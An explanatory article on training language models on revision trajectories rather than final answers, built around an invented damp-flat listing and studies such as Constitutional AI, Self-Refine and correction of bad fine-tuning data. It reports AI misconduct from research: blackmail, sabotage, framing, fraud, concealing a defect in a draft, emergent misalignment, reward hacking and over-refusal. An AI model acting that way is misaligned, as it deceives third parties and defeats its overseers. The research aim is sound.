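# Training on revision trajectories rather than final outputs to shape model values

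## What a revision trajectory is and how training can use it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of general text, then train it further to behave as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines to help with serious harm. Much of this later training relies on example answers, and a good answer often takes more than one try. A person or a model writes a draft, someone criticises it, and someone rewrites it until a version passes.

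A revision trajectory is the ordered record of work on a single answer: the first draft, any critiques, the versions in between and the final version. Developers usually do final-output training, in which they train on the final version and discard the rest. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022) when they dropped the critiques before training. The alternative is to train on the earlier steps too, in the hope of making the model's good behaviour more robust.

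### A listing for a damp flat

Take an invented case. A landlord asks an AI assistant for a listing and supplies the facts. The flat has one bedroom and gets the morning sun, the street is quiet, and the rent is £950 a month from 1 March. The outside wall of the bedroom goes damp every winter. He painted over the stain last week and would like the listing to leave the damp out. The first draft obliges:

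> Sunny one-bedroom flat on a quiet street, freshly painted and ready to move into. £950 a month, available from 1 March. Book a viewing today!

A reviewer, human or machine, writes a critique:

> The draft hides the damp, and "freshly painted" makes this worse because the paint covers the stain. A tenant with asthma could sign a lease relying on this description, so the revision should disclose the damp.

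The first revision does disclose it, stiffly:

> NOTICE: This property has a damp problem. Damp can harm health. Applicants proceed at their own risk. One-bedroom flat, £950 a month.

So the reviewer tries again:

> The draft is honest now, but the landlord can't use it. It doesn't say where the damp is or when it appears, it no longer mentions the sun or the quiet street, and it reads like a warning label.

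And the final version:

> Sunny one-bedroom flat on a quiet street, £950 a month from 1 March. One thing to know: the outside wall of the bedroom gets damp in winter. I have repainted it, but the cause still needs fixing, so please ask me about it at the viewing.
>
> (To the landlord: I put the damp in because a tenant will find it by December, and an angry tenant costs more than an honest sentence. If you can book a repair before the viewings, add the date; it will help the flat let.)

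Some notation will save words later. Call the landlord's request the prompt, $x$. The versions are $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $c_i$ is the critique that leads from $y_{i-1}$ to $y_i$. The damp-flat trajectory is then $(x, y_0, c_1, y_1, c_2, y_2)$, with $n = 2$. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, write trajectories for mathematics problems in nearly the same way. With the critiques renumbered to match, they split the probability of a whole trajectory into steps:

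$$p(y_0, c_1, y_1, \dots, c_n, y_n \mid x) = p(y_0 \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid x, y_{i-1})\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The model writes a draft given the request, a critique given the request and the draft, and a revision given all three. The formula assumes that each revision depends only on the request and the latest draft and critique. A training team can target any of these factors and leave the others alone. Final-output training targets $p(y_n \mid x)$, the probability of writing the finished answer directly from the request, which is not one of the factors when the trajectory includes a revision.

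### How a model learns from text

The basic tool is the next-token loss, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this stage of training. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next, summed over the text. A token given a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training nudges the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which makes the text more probable.

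Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this loss to chosen prompts and answers. Fine-tuning on $(x, y_2)$ makes every token of the final listing more probable. The loss gives "Sunny" and "damp" the same weight, so nothing in it marks the disclosure as the part that mattered.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, a preferred $y^+$ and a rejected $y^-$. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

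$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training began, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the frozen copy. Each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer. The loss depends only on the gap between these two movements and falls as the gap widens. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. So a model can learn to avoid the misleading listing without becoming more likely to write the good one.

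In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts rather than learning from a supplied target text. A scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *ManimCode* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write code for educational animations, applies this method to revision. The model samples eight revisions of a flawed program, and training makes those that score above the rest of the group more probable.

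Loss masking decides which tokens count. Multiply each token's loss by $m_t$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. Han and colleagues set $m_t = 0$ throughout a wrong first answer and $m_t = 1$ throughout the critique and revision that follow. The model reads the mistake without practising it. This is easy to get wrong by accident. For conversations with several turns, Lambert describes two common settings, one that puts the loss on the assistant's final turn only and one that puts it on every assistant turn. Store the damp-flat trajectory as a conversation, choose the latter, and the model trains on the very listing that the critique condemned.

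A masked draft is still in the model's context, though. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between a token's role as a target, when the model predicts it, and its role as context, when the model predicts later tokens. Masking removes only the first role. In experiments on training text with corrupted tokens, masking the loss at the corrupted positions failed, but keeping the loss on every token and marking the corrupted ones as "unreliable" in the input helped. Corrupted tokens are very different from misleading listings, but the result is a reason to label a bad draft as a draft rather than rely on masking alone.

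### What one trajectory yields

The same few hundred words about a damp flat can become at least six kinds of training example.

| Training example | Context, with no loss | Tokens that carry the loss | What the model sees in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer alone | $x$ | $y_2$ | $x$ |
| First and last version as a pair | $x$ | $y_2$ (preferred) and $y_0$ (rejected) | $x$ |
| Adjacent pairs | $x$ | $y_1$ over $y_0$; separately, $y_2$ over $y_1$ | $x$ |
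| Written edit sequence | $x$ and $y_0$ | The edits (delete "freshly painted", insert "gets damp in winter"), often followed by the resulting text | $x$ and a draft to repair |
| Critique plus revision | $x$ and $y_0$; separately, $x$ and $y_1$ | $c_1$ and $y_1$; separately, $c_2$ and $y_2$ | $x$ and a draft; the model writes a critique, then a new version |
| Recovery from the bad draft | $x$ and the masked opening of $y_0$ | A turn away from the draft, then $y_2$ | $x$; a bad opening appears only if the model or an attacker writes one |

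The differences in the right-hand column affect how the model has to be used. Training on the final answer or on pairs aims to improve what the model writes first. Edit sequences and critiques teach it to repair a draft, so whoever uses the model has to provide a draft and accept the extra text, or hope that skill at repair carries over into first attempts. Han and colleagues make the extra text part of the model's normal output. Their model writes an answer, a critique and, if necessary, a revision in one pass, and learns to stop when the critique is favorable. Recovery training adds no text when the answer starts well.

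A team can train on more than one kind of example. *ManimCode* trains a single model on several tasks from each trajectory. The model learns to write from the finished program, to review from the recorded scores and critique, and to revise from the revised programs. This makes fuller use of each trajectory, but if the model improves, it is hard to tell which kind of example helped.

### What "values" and "robust" mean here

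A model that discloses the damp in this listing might generally tend to be honest towards people its client would like to mislead, or it might only have learned to disclose damp. "Values" here means general dispositions, inferred from behaviour across many situations. This definition leaves open whether the model has feelings or convictions.

Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained models on documents about Claude's intended character. Afterwards the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Behaviour in a single setting can also mislead. In a test that offered the model a chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used another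 name. If a change of name can shift a disposition, only varied tests will show where that disposition holds.

"Robust" covers four measurable things. One is behaviour in situations unlike those in training, called out-of-distribution situations. A model trained on property listings might be tested on writing an advert for a car with a failing gearbox, or on managing a landlord's inbox, where it could quietly delete complaints. The test situations need to be far enough from training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios modelled on their own test lowered the failure rate on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

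Another test measures recovery after a bad start. The tester writes the opening of the answer or of the model's reasoning (a prefill) and counts how often the model changes course. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes its harmful prefills from a fixed sentence that promises a detailed plan, plus the next 100 tokens from a small, weakly aligned model. It uses the same procedure for training and testing, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test that varies the length of the unsafe opening and includes kinds of attack the model has not seen.

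Persistence through later training is measured by comparing the model before and after that training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the attack success rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that get an answer a judge model labels unsafe. A safety-trained model starts with a rate near zero. The experimenters then fine-tune it on data with no harmful content and no refusals, and measure the rate again. In the landlord example, the equivalent test would be to fine-tune the honest model on ten thousand ordinary property adverts and check whether "freshly painted" comes back.

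A model could achieve all of this by refusing to write listings, so the definition also requires that needless refusals don't increase. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues check for these with the XSTest benchmark, which uses harmless requests that an over-cautious model might refuse. Bad starts can also be over-cautious. For harmless prompts, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* prefills reasoning that leans towards refusal and trains the model to recover from it.

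### The two cases

The argument for trajectories has three premises, and any of them could fail.

The argument starts from the claim that a final answer does not show which of its features made it acceptable. The last damp-flat listing is honest and friendly, mentions the sun, and ends with a note to the landlord, and a model trained on it could pick up on any of these features. The earlier versions narrow this down, since $y_1$ adds the disclosure but loses the charm of $y_0$, and $y_2$ keeps the disclosure and restores the charm. One result from Kutasov and colleagues fits this worry. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation very like those in the test and never gave in. The rate of misbehaviour in the test, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than one would expect.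 Training on responses that also reasoned openly about ethics brought it down to about 3%, and a partial repeat with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. But those responses were still final answers, with better reasons in them, and the training included no drafts. A team also trains on thousands of final answers. Across enough of them, details such as the sun and the damp vary while the disclosure stays, and that may be enough for a model to learn which feature matters.

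A final answer also doesn't show a model how to recover from a bad start. If a model is trained only on $y_2$, its training never includes a half-written misleading listing, so it is never directly trained to continue from one well. Liu, Jia and colleagues made this argument in *Second Thoughts are Best* (2023). In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues extend it to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They note that earlier safety training shows these models only harmless reasoning, but the models still drift into unsafe reasoning under attack. Models that revise their answers often don't necessarily revise them well. In a pilot study of four reasoning models, Han and colleagues found that over 90% of revisions didn't change whether the answer was correct.

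Imitating trajectories does not necessarily supply the missing skill. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on structured trajectories, average accuracy dropped in two of them. In the larger of those two, it fell from 43.6% to 39.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.0%. These scores are from mathematics and knowledge tests, and the results may differ for values.

The remaining premise is that models in use do take bad courses of action. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled while acting as autonomous agents. Case studies like these show that such things happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary work. They also don't show whether a model that goes wrong at the first step needs to learn how to recover or just needs to learn a better first step.

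The opposing argument is that a good enough final answer already contains all the useful information. On this view, the critique adds nothing to the last damp-flat version, because the note to the landlord already gives the reason for the disclosure. The best support again comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each reply, reread the conversation beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended character, and then rewrote the reply. Training used only the rewritten version. Without the rewriting step, but with the rest of the pipeline in place, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, a nineteenfold difference by their calculation. Revision therefore made a large difference even without training on the drafts, though the experiment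 did not test whether including them would have helped further.

The wording of final answers may also affect how long good behaviour lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared stock refusals with safe answers written for the particular request, a contrast much like that between the bleach-bottle notice and the final listing. They found that a model learns a stock refusal within about 100 steps, much as it learns an arbitrary fixed sentence. The request-specific answers lasted slightly better but left most of the persistence problem unsolved. In one set of runs on Mistral-7B, further fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from about 11% to 70% even with the best-performing set of request-specific answers, while the six alternatives built from other kinds of answer ended between 73% and 87%.

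To separate the two cases, an experiment has to hold the final answers fixed. Both models should start from the same parameters and train on the same prompts and $y_n$, but only one should see the drafts and critiques. The experiment should also account for the amount of text, because the full damp-flat record has more than twice as many words as its last version, and extra training text can help for reasons unrelated to revision. *Reviser* (2026), which presents a system that writes and edits by moving a cursor, comes close to this design on ordinary text editing. It trained an editing model and a plain rewriter on the same examples, in the same order, for the same 187,797 steps, though the two started from different parameters.

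## Producing revisions and training only on the corrected answer

The model that wrote the draft, a stronger model or a person can write the revision. A person can also write only the critique and have a model revise the draft. This choice affects the cost and whether $y_n$ is actually better than $y_0$, an assumption behind every later step.

### Asking the model to revise its own work

The model that wrote a draft can also revise it, which avoids the need for a second model. The best-known version of this approach is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, stopping early if the feedback contains no further changes. The prompts include examples of useful feedback, which points to a phrase and proposes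 a concrete change. For each rewrite, the model has all the earlier drafts and feedback in its context. Its parameters don't change during this process.

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies, for example, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. People also preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its unrefined attempts, so extra tries alone don't explain the gain. Mathematics scores barely improved (92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4) because the models could not detect their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

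Feedback mattered more on some tasks than others. When rewriting reviews to express the opposite sentiment, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code run faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failures by hand. The feedback proposed the wrong fix in 61% of them and misidentified where the error was in 33%. Only 6% came from a model mishandling good feedback, so the critic seemed to be the main source of failure.

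### When self-criticism fails

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They had models review their own answers with no outside information, and accuracy fell. On school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, apparently because the request to review made it more likely to choose plausible wrong options. Earlier work had reported gains on the same tests, but it had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right.

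Huang and colleagues also criticized the prompts in one *Self-Refine* task, where the model has to write a text that includes a long list of given concepts. The feedback prompt explained this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved the fuller explanation into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. If a better first prompt would have produced the final answer in one call, a trajectory collected for training mostly records a weakness in the prompt.

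Those models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that self-correction helps most where an answer is easy to check. One of their tasks asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, which is hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on this task on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and made 13.25% wrong, so revision brought no net gain. The same model did worse after revision in Codenames, a word-association game, where it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the first clue was good.

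These gains should be discounted because Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer, which takes two or three calls to the model, with a first answer, which takes one. Using the extra calls another way might improve answers more. In the 2023 experiments, a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2% on maths problems, while a debate between copies of the same model scored 83.0% with the same number of responses.

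*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that correction improved results with or without outside resources, but the gains were more stable with them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that where self-correction works, the useful signal usually comes from outside the model, for example from a tool or running the code. It also cites evidence that models can fix an error once they know where it is, but have trouble finding it.

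Values are an awkward case because an honest property listing, for example, has no answer key. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction stabilizes across many tasks as the model's uncertainty falls. A model could still settle on a wrong answer, such as a listing that misleadingly says "freshly painted". A written standard should help, because it can replace an open question like "Is anything wrong with this listing?" with "Does it mention every defect the landlord disclosed?", which is close to the kind of check that models do well.

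Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks that a program can check, such as hitting an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences did not come from the first drafts, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 9B in 8.3% when both started from the same GLM-4 9B drafts. Model size was a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B overall. In failed runs, models often returned to an earlier version word for word.

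The 6% figure from *Self-Refine* came from strong models on two tasks, so it may not hold for other revisers. A team that wants a small model to revise its own drafts should first test whether it can do so when given good critiques. The team should also check that each revision fixes the problems identified in the critique before training on it.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues turned self-revision into training data a few months before *Self-Refine* appeared. Their model criticised its answers against written principles, which together form the "constitution" of the title. The supervised stage, which comes before a stage of reinforcement learning, works like this:

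1. **Collect prompts that invite harm.** Crowdworkers had written 42,496 red-team prompts, meaning prompts that try to draw a harmful answer out of a model. A pretrained model generated another 140,335 from examples, for a total of 182,831.
2. **Draft.** A model trained only to be helpful answers each prompt. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
3. **Critique.** The pipeline picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the same model how its answer falls short. The critique of the wifi answer is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
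4. **Revise.** The model rewrites the answer in the light of the critique, and now advises against the hacking.
5. **Repeat.** The revision takes the place of the draft, the pipeline picks a principle again, and the process continues until each prompt has four critique-revision pairs.
6. **Train.** The original prompt goes with each revision, and the first drafts and critiques go in the bin. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model for one pass over the result. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in two answers from the helpful model to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

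For the last step, the paper's overview mentions training on the final revised responses, but its method section specifies the revisions from all the steps. In the notation used earlier, the training examples are $(x, y_1)$, $(x, y_2)$, $(x, y_3)$ and $(x, y_4)$, or about 731,000 revised answers. Each is a separate example, so the training uses the intermediate versions but discards their order and the reasons for each change. In the damp flat example, the model would train on "NOTICE: This property has a damp problem" with the same weight as on the friendly listing that replaced it.

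Bai and colleagues scored the successive versions with preference models, which are trained to predict which answer people would prefer. With each revision, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and the experimenters found the benefit of later ones less obvious when they read them. They also warn that preference model scores become less reliable at the high end. The experiment did not compare training on all four revisions with training on the same number of examples from the fourth alone, so the effect of the intermediate versions is unknown.

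Crowdworkers then talked to the trained model and to others and picked the better replies. The model trained on revisions was more harmless but less helpful than the purely helpful model. It was less harmless than a model trained with reinforcement learning on human labels for both qualities, but those two models differed in training method as well as data. The crowdworkers' conversations also resembled the training prompts, so the results can't show how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

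Bai and colleagues tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking for a revision directly, with no critique first. Revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless for small models, but the difference was barely noticeable for large ones. When they read the critiques from their largest model (52 billion parameters), they found some reasonable ones, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still mostly less harmful than the drafts. The researchers kept the critiques in the pipeline because written reasoning might make the process more transparent.

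This test measured the quality of the revisions without training a model on the critiques. An inaccurate critique does limited damage if a team deletes it before training. A team that trains on the critiques needs much more accurate ones, because it would otherwise teach the model to make the same false accusations. Revision can help without any training on the intermediate steps, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues.

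### Feedback from people

People can supply the outside information that a self-critical model lacks without writing the revision themselves. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) started with 100 Reddit posts. A model summarised each post, and a person wrote feedback on the summary. The model then produced 20 refinements, and a program picked the one whose text was most similar to the feedback. This works because feedback often describes what the ideal summary would contain. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on only the chosen refinements. The approach later became known as imitation learning from language feedback. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI is close to a single round of it with machine-written feedback.

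The feedback clearly affected the refinements, which incorporated points from it 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing it. The effect on the trained model is less certain. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, which is a good result for 100 pieces of feedback. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries is more informative, because the two models differ mainly in the quality of their target text. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the model trained on refinements 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

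Only large models could use the feedback at that time. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%. Much smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, now revise well, but human feedback still takes a person's time for every answer.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

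The third option is to have a separate, competent model rewrite bad answers. The most careful test of this is Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. A team that finds such examples in its data would normally delete them. Epifano tested whether correcting them works better.

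Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples, training only a very small add-on to one layer of the model. Epifano randomly selected a quarter of the bad examples (1,712) and prepared three versions of the data. One left these examples unchanged, one deleted them, and one kept their prompts but replaced the answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the replacements, with instructions to give accurate and substantive advice at about the same length and in the same tone as the originals. All other examples stayed the same. Epifano trained on each version for 857 steps with the same three random seeds, which set the add-on's starting values and the order of the data.

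Each trained model answered 56 open questions 20 times each, and a judge model rated every answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that scored very low on alignment. Training on the unmodified data produced a misalignment rate of 28.5%.

| What happened to the chosen bad examples | 10% chosen | 25% chosen | 50% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 28.4% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
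| Corrected | 24.8% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| Reworded, with the bad advice kept | 29.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Deleted, with correct answers to new medical prompts added | not tested | 23.1% | not tested |
| Deleted, with the rewriter's answers to unrelated prompts added | not tested | 21.8% | not tested |

Deleting a quarter of the bad examples made no clear difference, while correcting them cut misalignment by about a third. The gap between correction and deletion was 7.3 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.5 to 13.2) because there were only three seeds. When half of the bad examples were corrected or deleted, the gap grew to 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5). At 10%, three seeds were too few to show whether correction worked better than deletion.

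Correction also improved the model's medical advice. When a quarter of the bad examples were edited, answers to 200 medical prompts kept out of training scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale after correction than after deletion. Multiple-choice medical exams would not have revealed the harm from the bad examples or the benefit of correcting them, because scores stayed within a point of the original model's on every pooled test while the judged quality of written answers varied by more than 50 points.

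The experiment's design makes deletion look a little worse than it is. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the model repeated examples from the shorter dataset. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples therefore reduced the number of times the model trained on bad advice by only about 14%, while correcting them reduced it by 25%. This probably explains little of the gap. In another version, Epifano deleted the same examples but restored the dataset to full length with 1,712 human-written answers about subjects such as bicycles and home repairs, and misalignment was still 26.3%.

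Fresh wording alone doesn't seem to explain why corrections help, since rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their advice brought no clear benefit. Correct answers from the original dataset did about as well as the rewriter's (25.1% and 24.8% at the 10% dose). It is harder to rule out that corrections help only as more good data, with no special connection to the mistakes they replace. In a test of this explanation, adding correct answers to *new* medical prompts achieved about half of correction's improvement over deletion. The remaining advantage of correcting answers to the original prompts was clear in the first three seeds. In three further seeds it was larger on average but too variable to count as established.

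The results on unrelated prompts strengthen the objection. The rewriter's answers to questions about bicycles, home repairs, the outdoors and pets reduced misalignment to 21.8%. That was, if anything, lower than with correct answers to new medical prompts, though Epifano did not set out to compare the two. Telling the rewriter to answer as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant made no measurable difference. When Epifano added those careful answers without deleting anything, misalignment fell to 22.7% but medical advice barely improved. Good answers on almost any subject seem to reduce general misalignment, but improving medical advice requires medical examples.

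Correction also beat deletion in other settings, by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice in place of bad medical advice. With examples of reward hacking, where a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task, the judged hacking score was 21 points out of 100 lower after correction than after deletion. That difference narrowly missed the threshold in Epifano's plan, and training on good answers to other prompts lowered the score just as much.

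Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, made a similar comparison while studying how to keep models safe as they learn a new task. They had each model generate its own safety examples and mixed these into the new training data at a ratio of one in ten. Some of the generated answers were unsafe. After the new training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 4.99% of test prompts when the unsafe answers had been left out, and to 0.58% when they had been revised and included. OLMo 2, which was safe to begin with, hardly changed (0.55% and 0.50%). Fang and colleagues also oversampled the revised answers, allowing them to make up as much as half of the safety examples, although less than a tenth of the answers the models generated were unsafe. Part of Llama 3's improvement may therefore come from concentrating on difficult prompts.

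Correction can also repair a model that is already misaligned. Starting from the models trained on the untouched data, Epifano continued training for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples, with roughly equal amounts of answer text. Misalignment fell from 28.5% to 14.9% with ordinary chat, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical prompts, and 2.4% with corrected answers to the original bad prompts. The medical advice recovered most of its quality but stayed more than 10 points below the original model's. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training, or whether prompts that resemble the bad training data would bring the misalignment back.

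None of these experiments trains on a trajectory. Epifano had a prompt, a bad answer and a corrected answer, but never put the two answers into one training example, whether as a masked draft, a critique or a preference pair. The repair experiment comes nearest, because the model trains first on the bad answer and later on its correction. If the contrast between the two taught the model something extra, training on corrections should have reduced misalignment more than training on correct answers to new prompts. It did not, but both results were so close to the original model's rate of about 0.6% that there was little room for a difference to appear.

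### What corrected answers leave untaught

Training on corrected answers alone can thus change what a model writes first, and the change can spread well beyond the subject of the corrections. Few methods take less work, since the answers need no special format and the critic can be unreliable as long as the revisions are good. But the model gets no practice at recovering from a bad start.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this gap by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer, then letting the model continue. Across 14 non-reasoning models, the chance of reaching the correct answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. The models evidently had the knowledge to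 correct many of the errors they left in their own answers.

Ordinary training data probably explains the gap. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in several widely used fine-tuning datasets and found that the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the gap by 76%, which suggests that adding a fairly small number of such examples to the usual final answers could provide much of what those answers lack.

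The test results limit what a training team should expect from such a supplement. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89% without training, so the models may need a prompt to look back more than they need a new skill. Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The tests covered mathematics, logic and factual questions, where a mistake has a definite correction. A model halfway through writing a misleading listing has to recognise a different kind of error, and its client may not want that error corrected.

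## Minimal edits as training data: the evidence from text classifiers

The first and last damp-flat listings differ in much besides honesty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the disclosure. One remedy is to use a minimal contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the few words that change their label or acceptability. Most research on training with such pairs concerns classifiers, which assign a text a label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative". In this method, called counterfactually augmented data, people change as little of a text as possible to flip its label, and the classifier trains on both versions. Classifiers don't generate text, so applying these results to the behaviour of a model that does is an inference.

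### Flipping the verdict of a film review

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on words that only correlate with a label. In their film review data, "horror" correlated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones, though neither word expresses an opinion. They sampled 2,500 reviews and gave each to two paid workers, who had to reverse the opinion, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Workers swapped adjectives, added sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The researchers kept one revision per review and used 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training.

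A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, trained on the original reviews, scored 80.0% on new originals but 51.0% on their edited versions, no better than guessing. When trained on both versions, it scored 83.7% and 87.3%. Training on 3,400 original reviews, twice as many as before, gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so the amount of data explains little of the gain on edited versions. In the combined data, "horror" appeared equally often under both labels and stopped predicting either.

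The score on edited reviews is high partly because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. Kaushik and colleagues also ran a harder test, trying five kinds of classifier on text from other sources (Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets), with 3,400 training reviews in every case. Training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT, a network already trained on a large body of general text, gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

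### Why editing can help

A follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, gives an explanation in a model with two features. The feature $x_1$ (say, the verdict words) determines the label, and $x_2$ (say, the genre) only shares a common cause with $x_1$. If a linear regression can measure $x_1$ perfectly, it gives $x_2$ no weight. If the measurement is noisy, $x_2$ contains extra information about the true value of $x_1$, and the regression uses it. Set every coefficient and variance in their formulas to 1, add noise of variance $v$ to $x_1$, and the weights are

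$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3+2v}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v}{3+2v}$$

With no noise, the coefficients on the verdict ($x_1$) and genre ($x_2$) are 1 and 0. At $v = 3$ both are one third, so the regression relies on genre as much as on the verdict. Text is not noisy in this sense, but the researchers argue that a network's imperfect reading of it has a similar effect. Editing removes the problem because $x_1$ flips between the two versions while $x_2$ stays the same, so $x_2$ has no relation to the label.

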